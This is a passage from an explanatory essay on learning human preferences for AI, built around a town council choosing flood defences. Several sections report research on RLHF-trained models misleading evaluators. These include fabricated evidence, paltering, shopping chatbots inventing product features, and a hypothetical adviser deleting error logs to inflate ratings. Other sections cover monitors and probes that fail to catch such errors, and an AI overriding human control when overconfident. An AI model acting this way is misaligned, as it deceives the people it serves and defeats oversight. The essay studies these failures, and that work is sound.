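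Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long document, and that many companies have to shorten texts because they lack the computing power of the leading laboratories. The first point has some force, because the worrying case is an evaluator who can't check the evidence. But the policy can usually see the evidence even when the evaluator doesn't read it, and the original experiment mostly prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. The question-answering figures therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary training.

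The programming result is more reliable. The code cut about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result depends on only ten students. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the two question-answering experiments and did not repeat any of the human evaluations.

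They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learned from users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence of a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline, but on one of the paper's benchmarks the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

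The Llama models in the dispute had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Modelling a person with limited thought

If people can't evaluate options perfectly, the adviser could use a more realistic model of how they choose. The Bradley-Terry rule adds the same amount of noise to an easy choice as to a hard one. Cognitive scientists have proposed *computationally rational* models, which assume that people choose as well as their limited minds allow. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned one of these into a practical method for learning preferences in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*.

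The model assumes that the council member has two sources of information about each set of options. One is a noisy impression of each option's overall utility, as in Thurstone's model. The other is a set of attribute comparisons, such as which plan is cheaper, and she sometimes gets these wrong too. She combines the two and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The model represents limited thought only by the size of the errors, with no penalty for time or effort.

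This can explain a pattern that the Plackett-Luce model rules out. In De Peuter and colleagues' example, 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. A travel agent then adds the same London trip without the coffee. Under Plackett-Luce, adding an option cannot raise another option's share, so at most 30% should now pick London with coffee. In experiments, adding such a decoy often leads more people to choose the option that beats it, so the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%.

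A person who can't evaluate options well has good reason to behave this way. Suppose the council member is comparing two drainage plans and can't estimate the utility of either. She starts by assuming that the utilities of such plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She then notices that plan A is better in every respect than a third plan. The better of two random draws from this distribution averages 0.56, so her best estimate for plan A rises to 0.56, while her estimate for plan B stays at 0. If she could evaluate both plans accurately, she would learn almost nothing from the third plan.

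De Peuter and colleagues tested the model on four sets of human choices. The table shows the total prediction error on choices held out from training, where lower is better. The "context" model is an existing extension of Bradley-Terry in which the importance of each attribute depends on the available options. The last column shows the error when the context model is combined with the computationally rational model.

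| Choices between | Bradley-Terry | Context | Computationally rational | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The computationally rational model predicted choices better than Bradley-Terry on every dataset, but only by about 1% to 6%. It did worse than the context model on voting districts and cars, although the difference on cars was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the car data contained too few different sets of options to train it well.

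The computationally rational model had a much larger advantage in recovering utilities than in predicting choices. Separate groups of people had ranked six sets of voting districts by how compact they looked. Each model inferred utilities from pairwise choices and used them to order the same districts. The computationally rational model agreed with people's rankings on about 81% of pairs, compared with 64% for the context model and 58% for Bradley-Terry. Six sets is a small test, but this accuracy matters more than slightly better prediction of the next choice for an adviser that uses utilities to judge new proposals.

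All four datasets describe options by a short list of attributes, such as a hotel's price and average review. De Peuter and colleagues also simulated the design of a water drainage network. The method made good recommendations after fewer than ten queries, but the simulated designers chose exactly as the model assumes. As the researchers acknowledge, applying the model directly to written answers would ignore the work of reading and interpreting them. If the council member has read only the summary of a four-hundred-page plan, she may have a precise opinion only of the summary.

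People can also get better at judging with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an observer who watches a person act while she is still learning which actions work best. If the observer knows only that her average shortfall from the best action eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can do nearly as well as she does by copying her latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how she values the other actions, because she may stop trying them. The observer can recover her full utilities if she keeps choosing with Bradley-Terry-style noise while her own estimates improve. This theory covers observed actions. An adviser that asks for rankings can do better by continuing to ask about options she would no longer choose.

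### Answers from people who cannot choose

Sometimes more thought doesn't produce a preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that developers usually force people to pick one of two answers, even if the answers are *incomparable* to them. Two answers are incomparable to a person if she prefers neither but doesn't consider them equally good. If she is shown the same pair again, she may choose differently, and the learning system will treat her as irrational when she only lacked a way to say that she couldn't choose.

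Suppose the council member cannot compare a levee with a wetland, because she has no way to weigh dry houses against a living river. If the adviser insists on an answer, she picks at random. The adviser then offers a cheaper version of the levee. She prefers it to the dearer one 95% of the time, but the saving doesn't help her weigh houses against the river, so she still picks at random between the cheaper levee and the wetland. Fitting the Bradley-Terry rule to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives:

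| Comparison | Her actual choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper levee over dearer levee | 95% | 79% |
| Cheaper levee over wetland | 50% | 66% |
| Wetland over dearer levee | 50% | 66% |

The adviser would conclude that she prefers the cheaper levee to the wetland and the wetland to the more expensive levee. She holds neither of those preferences, only a preference for the cheaper levee over the more expensive one, which the fitted model understates. More answers of the same kind would not correct these errors.

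An "I cannot compare these" button would keep the random answers out of the data. It would also let tired evaluators skip difficult comparisons, leaving the reward model with the least data on the plans that are hardest to judge.

Benavoli and colleagues connect this to whether an AI will accept human control. In their model, a robot can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a person. If the person is fully rational, the robot always leaves the decision to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants, and it may override her if it is too certain. Forced choices increase this risk because they make a careful person look more error-prone than she is.

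### Proofs that arrive faster than people can check them

Checking new mathematics is an extreme case of a judgment that takes more thought than most evaluators can give. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who spent a working week on each family would need more than seven years to check them all.

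Few people are available to share this work. In February, when an internal model attempted ten research problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised areas was hard to establish without expert review. Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The quick response is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors remain in manuscripts that nobody has read closely.

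Suppose a developer asked mathematicians to rank these manuscripts and trained a new model on the results. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Even if the solution were correct, he might well rank a clear but wrong proof above it. Training on such rankings should produce clearer proofs, which would be useful, but it would reward correctness only as far as readers could check it.

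Machine-checked proof avoids this problem for statements that someone can write in a formal language. Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the mathematician can rely on the check without following the argument or trusting the AI that wrote it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The rest still depend on human readers, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors.

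Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. A valid proof may also be unoriginal or unimportant. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that OpenAI had published ten earlier results with Lean versions around the start of August. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, a problem the formal check could not have revealed.

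The town could use similar checks for parts of a drainage plan. A computer could prove that no pipe will overflow given the stated rainfall and pipe sizes, but not that the rainfall forecast is right or that protecting the houses is worth moving twelve families.

### Help from another AI

When nobody can state a judgment formally, a second AI can criticise a plan before the council member ranks it. Checking a specific criticism is often much easier than finding the fault. If the critic reports that step seven needs a pump that step three removes, she can check this by reading those two steps.

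A criticism is harder to use when the person judging can't check it. A writer in *Information Age* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about at least one of the high-profile manuscripts, and the response described the result as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. That verdict might be correct, but a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the proof or the critic is wrong. To find out, the reader would need the same expert audit that the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

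False alarms can also damage the rankings. Suppose 10 of 100 plans have a serious flaw, and the critic flags 80% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones, which is 8 flawed plans and 18 sound ones. If the council member ranks every flagged plan at the bottom, most of the plans there will be sound, and the reward model will learn the critic's mistakes as her preferences.

A critic that finds deliberately planted faults may miss the faults that training produces. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier study had used this technique on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe scored 99.3% on that model, where guessing would score 50%, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues also reported in 2024 that most research on critiques,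 splitting tasks and debate had not tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. They named one 2022 study of AI-written critiques as an exception.

Splitting a plan into parts replaces one question that is too large for the council member with several smaller ones. A hydrologist could judge the rainfall estimate and an accountant the price. This works if someone can judge each part separately and if the parts determine the whole. The programming experiment provides indirect evidence for both conditions. Before RLHF, the model often divided its programs into separate functions, and evaluators could locate an error inside one of them. After RLHF, its programs were more tangled and harder to divide. The students could still split the question of whether a program worked into a few tests, but a wrong program could pass them all because its errors appeared only in cases the students hadn't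 tried.

The parts must also be few enough, or judged reliably enough, that mistakes don't accumulate. If a plan has ten parts and evaluators judge each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, they will judge all ten correctly only about 60% of the time.

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side, which made it easier for a model to mislead them by inventing evidence or quoting selectively. An opponent who knew the passage could have pointed out the missing lines. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, an earlier study, found the effect its title describes in debates over the same kind of passages. Chandna and colleagues point out that its judges could also use a tool that checked quotations against the text. The tool catches invented quotations,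 but an opponent is still needed to expose a misleading selection of real ones. Neither helps if the decisive fact is missing from the text and unknown to both debaters.

Any of these aids can bring the helper's own errors into the rankings. Suppose the council member and her AI critic each miss 40% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 16% of those flaws. But if the critic is a copy of the adviser, it may overlook flaws that the adviser wrote into the plan. In the worst case, the critic finds only flaws the council member would have noticed anyway, and 40% still get through.

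A critic trained on her approval is also risky, because it may learn to write criticism that she finds convincing whether or not it is true. The help is most reliable when she can check each claim against evidence that the AI didn't write. She can do that for a quotation or a pump listed on page 30, but not for a claim about how the river will behave in twenty years.

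## When people are wrong about what the actions will do

An evaluator with all the time she needs can still rank a bad action first because she is wrong about what it will do. Suppose the council member cares only about whether Mill Lane stays dry in the next big flood, and values a dry lane at 10 and a flooded one at 0. She is comparing the levee with the buyouts, which would clear the lowest houses so that floodwater can spread over their plots instead of into the lane. The expected utility of each action is 10 times the probability that it keeps the lane dry.

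| | Chance she believes | Expected utility on her beliefs | True chance | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 90% | 9 | 40% | 4 |
| Buyouts | 60% | 6 | 70% | 7 |

The levee is better by 3 given her beliefs, so the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that she will prefer it 95% of the time. It is worse by 3 given the true chances, so she would choose it only 5% of the time if she knew them.

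### Different people, same answers

The adviser sees only the 95% preference. Two other residents could give the same answers while knowing the true chances of failure, 60% for the levee and 30% for the buyouts. One values a dry street at 10 and letting the families keep their homes at 6, so the levee is worth 4 + 6 = 10 to him and the buyouts are worth 7. The other wants the street to flood, perhaps because he hopes to buy the land cheaply. He values a flooded street at 10 and a dry one at 0, so the levee is worth 6 to him and the buyouts are worth 3.

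All three people prefer the levee by 3. The adviser should recommend the buyouts to the council member and the levee to the man who wants families to stay, but it cannot tell from the rankings which of them it is advising.

When only the street matters, the comparison fixes just one number:

(value of dry street − value of flooded street) × (believed chance with levee − believed chance with buyouts) = 3

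The council member fits this as 10 × 0.3, and the man who wants a flood fits it as −10 × −0.3. Someone with 30 × 0.1 would fit too. Adding more measures to the list doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown belief.

The adviser needs a question that doesn't depend on her own forecasts. If it asked her to compare a dry street with a flooded one, she would choose the dry street almost every time, which would show that she doesn't want floods but hardly show how much she minds them. To measure that, it could describe two floodgates that engineers have tested, one that holds 80% of the time and one that holds 50%. If she prefers the better gate 95% of the time, a dry street is worth 10 more to her than a flooded one. To find out whether she also cares about families staying, the adviser would have to ask about a dry street with and without them. This works only if she accepts the engineers'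 figures.

### What a person judges in part of a course of action

Short clips make the problem harder, because a clip stops before most of the consequences arrive. The adviser needs a rule for how she scores what she has seen. Christiano and colleagues' rule adds up the rewards for each step:

reward so far = r1 + r2 + … + rT

Suppose the adviser runs the town's sluice gates on a rainy night. In clip A it keeps the upper gate shut and nothing floods, but the reservoir ends up nearly full. In clip B it opens the gate, which floods a car park but leaves room for more rain. The reward is 0 for A and −1 for B because of the flooded car park, so this rule predicts that she will usually choose A. Anyone who expects the reservoir to overflow would choose B. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which one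 car is speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another escapes such a crash with a scrape.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a course of action falls short of the best one available:

regret = V\*(start) − (r1 + … + rT) − V\*(end)

V\* is the total reward the agent can still get from a given point if it acts as well as possible. On the rainy night, the best plan floods only the car park, so V\* is −1 at the start. It is −20 when the reservoir is full and 0 after the gate has opened. Clip A has a regret of −1 − 0 + 20 = 19 and clip B has a regret of −1 + 1 − 0 = 0, so the rule predicts B.

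That formula applies when each action has only one possible result. Where luck plays a part, regret adds up the shortfall of each decision:

regret = sum over steps of [V\*(situation) − Q\*(situation, action)]

Q\* is the total reward expected from taking the action and then acting as well as possible. Judged by Q\*, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that the reward-so-far rule always assumes people have preferences over outcomes, while regret also allows for preferences over decisions.

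To compare the two rules, the team taught online participants a game in which a delivery van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Regret predicted these preferences best, with an error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward so far and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few answers to learn from, although both rules did well with many.

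These participants had just learned how the game worked. Using regret to interpret preferences requires an evaluator like them, whose beliefs are right about both how the world works and what the best plan would achieve. If she is wrong, a learner that assumes she is right will treat her mistake as one of her values. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, so she prefers it to go left. A learner with a correct map will infer that she assigns a large reward to the left edge.

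Marklund and Van Roy's own rule adds her expectations to the rewards she has seen:

expected return = r1 + … + rT + V(end)

This V has no star because it represents what she expects to follow, whether or not she is right. The adviser fits V and the rewards together from her answers. It can separate them because her score for a clip includes everything she expects from the last situation, but only the immediate reward of each earlier one. For example, the council member gives a 9 to a clip that ends with a finished levee, but a 0 to a longer clip that goes on to show the street under water, so she can't have valued the levee for its own sake.

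| What she judges | What the adviser must assume about her beliefs |
|---|---|
| Reward so far | They play no part in her answer |
| Regret | They are correct about the world and about the best plan |
| Expected return | They may be wrong, but stay the same from clip to clip |

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One had correct beliefs, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same rewards from both. The method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square, because V then cancels out. A designer can get the same benefit by comparing plans that leave the river in the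 same state.

The test used only simulated people, who followed the rule exactly. Marklund and Van Roy's analysis shows that if people judge by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three rules is sure to recover what they want. The method also depends on evaluators seeing some outcomes. An evaluator who simply chooses between the levee and the buyouts sees none, so the adviser can learn only what the evaluator expects from each.

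### When a means looks like an end

An adviser that applies the reward-so-far rule to someone who is thinking ahead will confuse what she wants with what she thinks will lead to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

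The paper proves that this confusion can be complete. Suppose people judge by expected return, and a learner applies the reward-so-far rule to their comparisons of single steps from the same situation. With enough data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so the learner treats every promising situation as an end in itself. Marklund and colleagues point out that the rewards learned in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments already showed signs of such anticipation.

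In the paper's example, even a slight confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour, although rewarding progress often makes training faster. An agent waits in an ordinary state for, say, 100 steps on average. It then enters a preparatory state with a reward of −1 per step, from which it can move to a goal with a reward of 100 before returning to the waiting state. Pursuing the goal earns (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97 per step.

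If the reward model wrongly gives the preparatory state a score of 5, pursuing the goal scores (100 + 5) / 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the preparatory state scores 5 per step. The trained agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step.

The theorem covers only this example with three states. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can only rarely reach its real goal but can stay in a bad state that looks promising. They leave a general proof to later research, but their expectation seems plausible for public works.

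### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can also be wrong about what an AI has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of an AI's behaviour and choose according to what they believe about the rest. It gives conditions under which RLHF provably leads to at least one of two failures. *Deceptive inflation* means making performance look better than it is, and *overjustification* means giving up real value to make a good impression.

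Suppose the adviser runs the town's pumps at night, and the council member sees only a log in the morning. A successful night is worth 10 and a failed one 0. When the log shows no errors, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the pumps worked, so she rates the night 8. When it shows an error, she rates the night 0. The pumps actually work on 60% of nights. An adviser that logs every error gets an average rating of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, but one that deletes the errors gets 8 every night, which is called deceptive inflation. The true average is 6 in both cases, and it will fall if nobody finds out that the pumps need repair.

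Overjustification can happen even if the pumps always work. The council member still gives a clean log a rating of 8, because she can't be sure that they do. The adviser could interrupt the pumping every hour to photograph the dry street. The interruptions would cause damage that lowers the true value from 10 to 9, but the photographs would remove her doubt and raise her rating from 8 to 9.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an account of research by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, opens with an assistant that installs software. Such an assistant could hide its error messages or fill its log with needless detail.

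The paper also considers a learner that correctly accounts for the parts of the behaviour the evaluator can't see. This can help, but some ambiguity may remain however much feedback she gives. For example, if two different nights always produce the same log, the learner can infer from her ratings only a weighted average of what the two are worth to her. Lang and colleagues caution against applying RLHF blindly when evaluators see only part of what happens.

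### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the learner knew what the evaluator believed, it could apply her feedback to the event she had in mind. Someone who approves of the robot hand because she thinks it has grasped the ball is showing that she likes grasping, even though none took place. Lang and Forré turn this idea into a formal method. Utility is again a weighted sum of features, but the amounts a person believes in can differ from the actual ones:

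her rating = w1 × believed amount of feature 1 + w2 × believed amount of feature 2 + …

true value = w1 × actual amount of feature 1 + w2 × actual amount of feature 2 + …

For the flood measures, let the first feature be the chance of a dry street and the second be 1 if the families stay and 0 if they leave. The council member rates the levee 9, which gives 0.9 × w1 + w2 = 9. Several pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including w1 = 10 and w2 = 0, or w1 = 0 and w2 = 9. She rates the buyouts 6, which gives 0.6 × w1 = 6, so w1 must be 10 and w2 must be 0. Using these weights with the true chances, the adviser gets 4 for the levee and 7 for the buyouts, so it recommends the buyouts even though she rated the levee higher.

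Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no such ambiguity about the value of any possible course of events. This is guaranteed when her beliefs about the things she rates are varied enough that weighted sums of them can produce every combination of features that can really occur. The levee's rating alone did not meet that condition.

The calculation is correct only if the adviser's model of her beliefs is right. Suppose it sees her 95% preference for the levee and assumes she gives the levee a 50% chance, when she really gives it 90%. It then calculates the gap between the levee and the buyouts as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The only value of a dry street that fits is 3 / −0.1 = −30, so the adviser concludes she strongly wants the street to flood.

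Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features she cares about. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it is complete and *covers* the exact one, meaning it can represent every set of values and feedback the exact model allows. They suggest building a broad model from the internal representations of a large AI system, if weighted sums can translate the system's features into human ones. The proposal is preliminary, and no experiment supports it.

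Behaviour is another source of evidence about beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine used it in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) to infer beliefs about dynamics, or how the world responds to actions. A learner can assume that a person acts sensibly given her beliefs, and search for beliefs that would make her actions sensible. But actions depend on both values and beliefs, just as rankings do, so the learner needs to know the person's goal. For example, the adviser could give the council member a flood simulator and tell her to keep the street dry. If she keeps building levees, that shows she thinks levees will keep it dry.

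*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies false beliefs caused by poor memory. Someone who misremembers where she last had her phone may look for it in places that seem absurd. The method keeps many guesses about how quickly a person forgets and, for each of these, many guesses about what she remembers now. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that action best. In a simulated T-shaped maze, where the agent had to remember an object to know which arm to enter, the method recovered the agent's rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps.

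However, the method had a lot of help in the simulation. It already had a correct model of the maze and the general form of forgetting, and it worked out the agent's best actions from a known goal. The council member may have got her ideas about levees from a newspaper, and a model of memory wouldn't detect that. Marklund and Van Roy add that actions alone don't show whether a person is happy with the result, which a choice between clips can reveal if the clips include outcomes.

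### Judging after the outcome

A more direct remedy is to show the evaluator what happened before she ranks anything. Her answer is then *hindsight feedback*, whereas *foresight feedback* relies on her own prediction. Showing her the outcome also makes the choice between rules for scoring clips matter less. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret and reward so far give identical predictions when two courses of action start from the same situation, involve no chance and run to their end. Expected return also gives the same answer in this case, because there is nothing left to predict.

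People in a town can't wait decades for a flood before they answer a query. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the outcome. After an AI gives advice, a simulated customer acts on it and a world model generates the result. A judge says which advice was better only after this simulation.

The team tried this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the customer has three televisions to choose from and needs one with 8K resolution. The chatbot can read a table of features that the customer cannot see. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the judge and generated the outcomes. The team collected 11,000 of its preferences for each task.

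It measured real utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest item with that feature, divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a common reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

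| Training | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate feedback, while real utility fell. In one conversation, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions met the requirement.

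Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
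| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The result is convincing for this kind of advice, where a customer can't check a claim before buying but soon finds out whether it was true. However, the participants were not spending their own money, and the training data came from a simulated judge. That judge agreed with the majority of 30 people throughout a separate check, but the check covered only ten scenarios.

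### Can the AI's own world model supply the outcomes?

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight feedback works even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but this can't influence a simulation that runs without access to the conversation. The chatbot therefore has nothing to gain from it, even if the simulation contains errors.

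They tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, the real utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger world model and −0.71 using immediate feedback. This supports the claim that hindsight removes much of the incentive to mislead.

However, a world model for shopping can be very simple, because the product table already lists whether a television has 8K resolution. There is no such table for future floods. Suppose the adviser's world model makes the same mistake as the council member, giving the levee a 90% chance of success and the buyouts 60%. The adviser shows her one simulated future for each measure, and she picks the one with the dry street, or guesses if both futures end the same way.

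| Source of the simulated futures | Only levee keeps street dry | Only buyouts keep street dry | Same result | How often she picks the levee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 12% | 42% | 46% | 35% |
| Mistaken world model | 36% | 6% | 58% | 65% |

With the mistaken model, hindsight feedback leads to the wrong measure, although nobody has tried to deceive her. The feedback would also look more trustworthy than her own forecast, because she appears to be judging results. With the true chances, it leads to the right measure but understates how much better that measure is. If she picks the buyouts 65% of the time, the Bradley-Terry rule gives a gap of only about 0.6 instead of 3, because the single future she sees for each measure reflects luck as well as merit. Showing her many futures for each measure would reduce the effect of luck but would not correct a mistaken model.

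The paper's theorem doesn't cover mistaken forecasts. It limits the error that comes from ending the outcome after N steps, which is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A longer simulation leaves out less of the future, but the theorem gives no limit on the error if the simulated steps are wrong.

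A correct simulation can also leave out something important. In one of the team's failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model, so the real utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated outcome in this version showed only the product the customer had bought, so the judge couldn't see that the chatbot had left out a cheaper one. The team also tested a version that reveals everything, but using it for a flood plan would mean simulating every measure the town might have chosen instead.

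Developers also have to keep the chatbot's words out of the simulation. If the world model reads the conversation before it generates an outcome, a confident claim about 8K resolution may change that outcome. Simulated outcomes could also be distorted if training changes the world model along with the policy, because training would then reward forecasts that the judge rates highly.

### The text that comes with an action

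An adviser usually explains the action it proposes, and the explanation can change what the evaluator believes. The council member's rating of the buyouts is 10 times the chance she gives them of working. A paragraph that raises her estimate from 60% to 90% raises her rating from 6 to 9, as much as if she had learned of a real improvement. Rewriting a paragraph is much easier than improving a flood defence, so a policy trained on her ratings is likely to learn to persuade her before it learns to propose better actions.

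The shopping chatbots learned something similar, which Liang and colleagues call a *positive illusion*, in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and omits or plays down bad ones. Wen and colleagues had found that made-up evidence became more convincing after RLHF, but their evaluators were short of time. The shoppers could not have discovered the truth even with more time, because they had no access to the product table.

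Removing the explanations would also remove useful information. An honest paragraph about how levees have performed could lower the council member's estimate for the levee to 40% and raise her estimate for the buyouts to 70%. Her ranking would reverse, and the town would be better off. True and false explanations both work by changing her beliefs, so a change in her ranking doesn't show whether the adviser's explanation was true.

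The designer could have someone with no stake in the ranking write the explanations. The designer could also make the adviser state its forecasts as numbers and reward it for their accuracy, separately from the ranker's approval. If it gives each of ten culvert repairs a 90% chance of holding through the winter, about nine should hold. The town can check that by spring, but it may wait thirty years for a flood that tests a forecast about the levee.

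## When an action does not fit any human concept

The council member thought the levee had a 90% chance of keeping Mill Lane dry, when the chance was 40%. One sentence could correct her because she already knows what a dry lane is. Some corrections are impossible because they would require a concept she lacks.

Suppose the adviser proposes a timetable for opening and closing forty small sluice gates along the valley in an order that looks arbitrary. The plan is cheap, no family has to move, and the adviser correctly forecasts that the lane will stay dry. But the plan's main effect is on a quantity, q, that the adviser computes from thousands of readings of soil, silt, water and traffic. This quantity predicts a good deal about the valley's future, but hydrologists and farmers have no word for it. The council member can be right about everything she can name and still rank the timetable without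 considering its main effect.

Any example like this is imperfect, because a property that someone can describe already partly fits human concepts. A historical case is easier to picture. Wentworth suggests in *The Pointers Problem* that the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted the world model of premodern thinkers. A medieval farmer could have ranked gene-edited wheat against ordinary wheat by yield and taste, but he had no concept of a gene.

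### What the rankings teach about q

Suppose the utility of a flood measure is a weighted sum of three features:

u = w1 × cost + w2 × families moved + w3 × q

For now, let w3 be the weight the council member would give q if she understood it. If every measure she has ranked so far has the same q, all values of w3 give her rankings the same probability. The likelihood is then *flat* in w3, so we can't learn anything about w3 from her rankings, as with the candidates that all moved the same number of families.

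Suppose the adviser initially assumes that w3 is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The timetable scores 3 on q, so q's contribution to its utility has a standard deviation of 3 × 2 = 6. The number of rankings does not change this uncertainty.

Suppose the timetable is better than the levee by 3 on cost and families, and the levee has a q of 0. On those two features alone, she would prefer the timetable 95% of the time. Once the adviser includes its uncertainty about q, there is a 31% chance that the timetable is worse overall. A pessimistic adviser that subtracts one standard deviation would give the timetable an advantage of 3 − 6 = −3 and keep the levee. A reward model that outputs only a score, with no measure of uncertainty, would not show this risk.

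This is an extreme case of what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The problem is that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

The result is worse if q did vary among the ranked measures but the council member couldn't perceive it. Suppose the adviser shows her pairs of measures that differ by 1 in q and are otherwise equally good. She picks at random, but the adviser wrongly assumes she took q into account. Its estimate of w3 settles near 0, with a standard deviation of about 2/√(N + 1) after N comparisons. The table shows the resulting uncertainty about the timetable.

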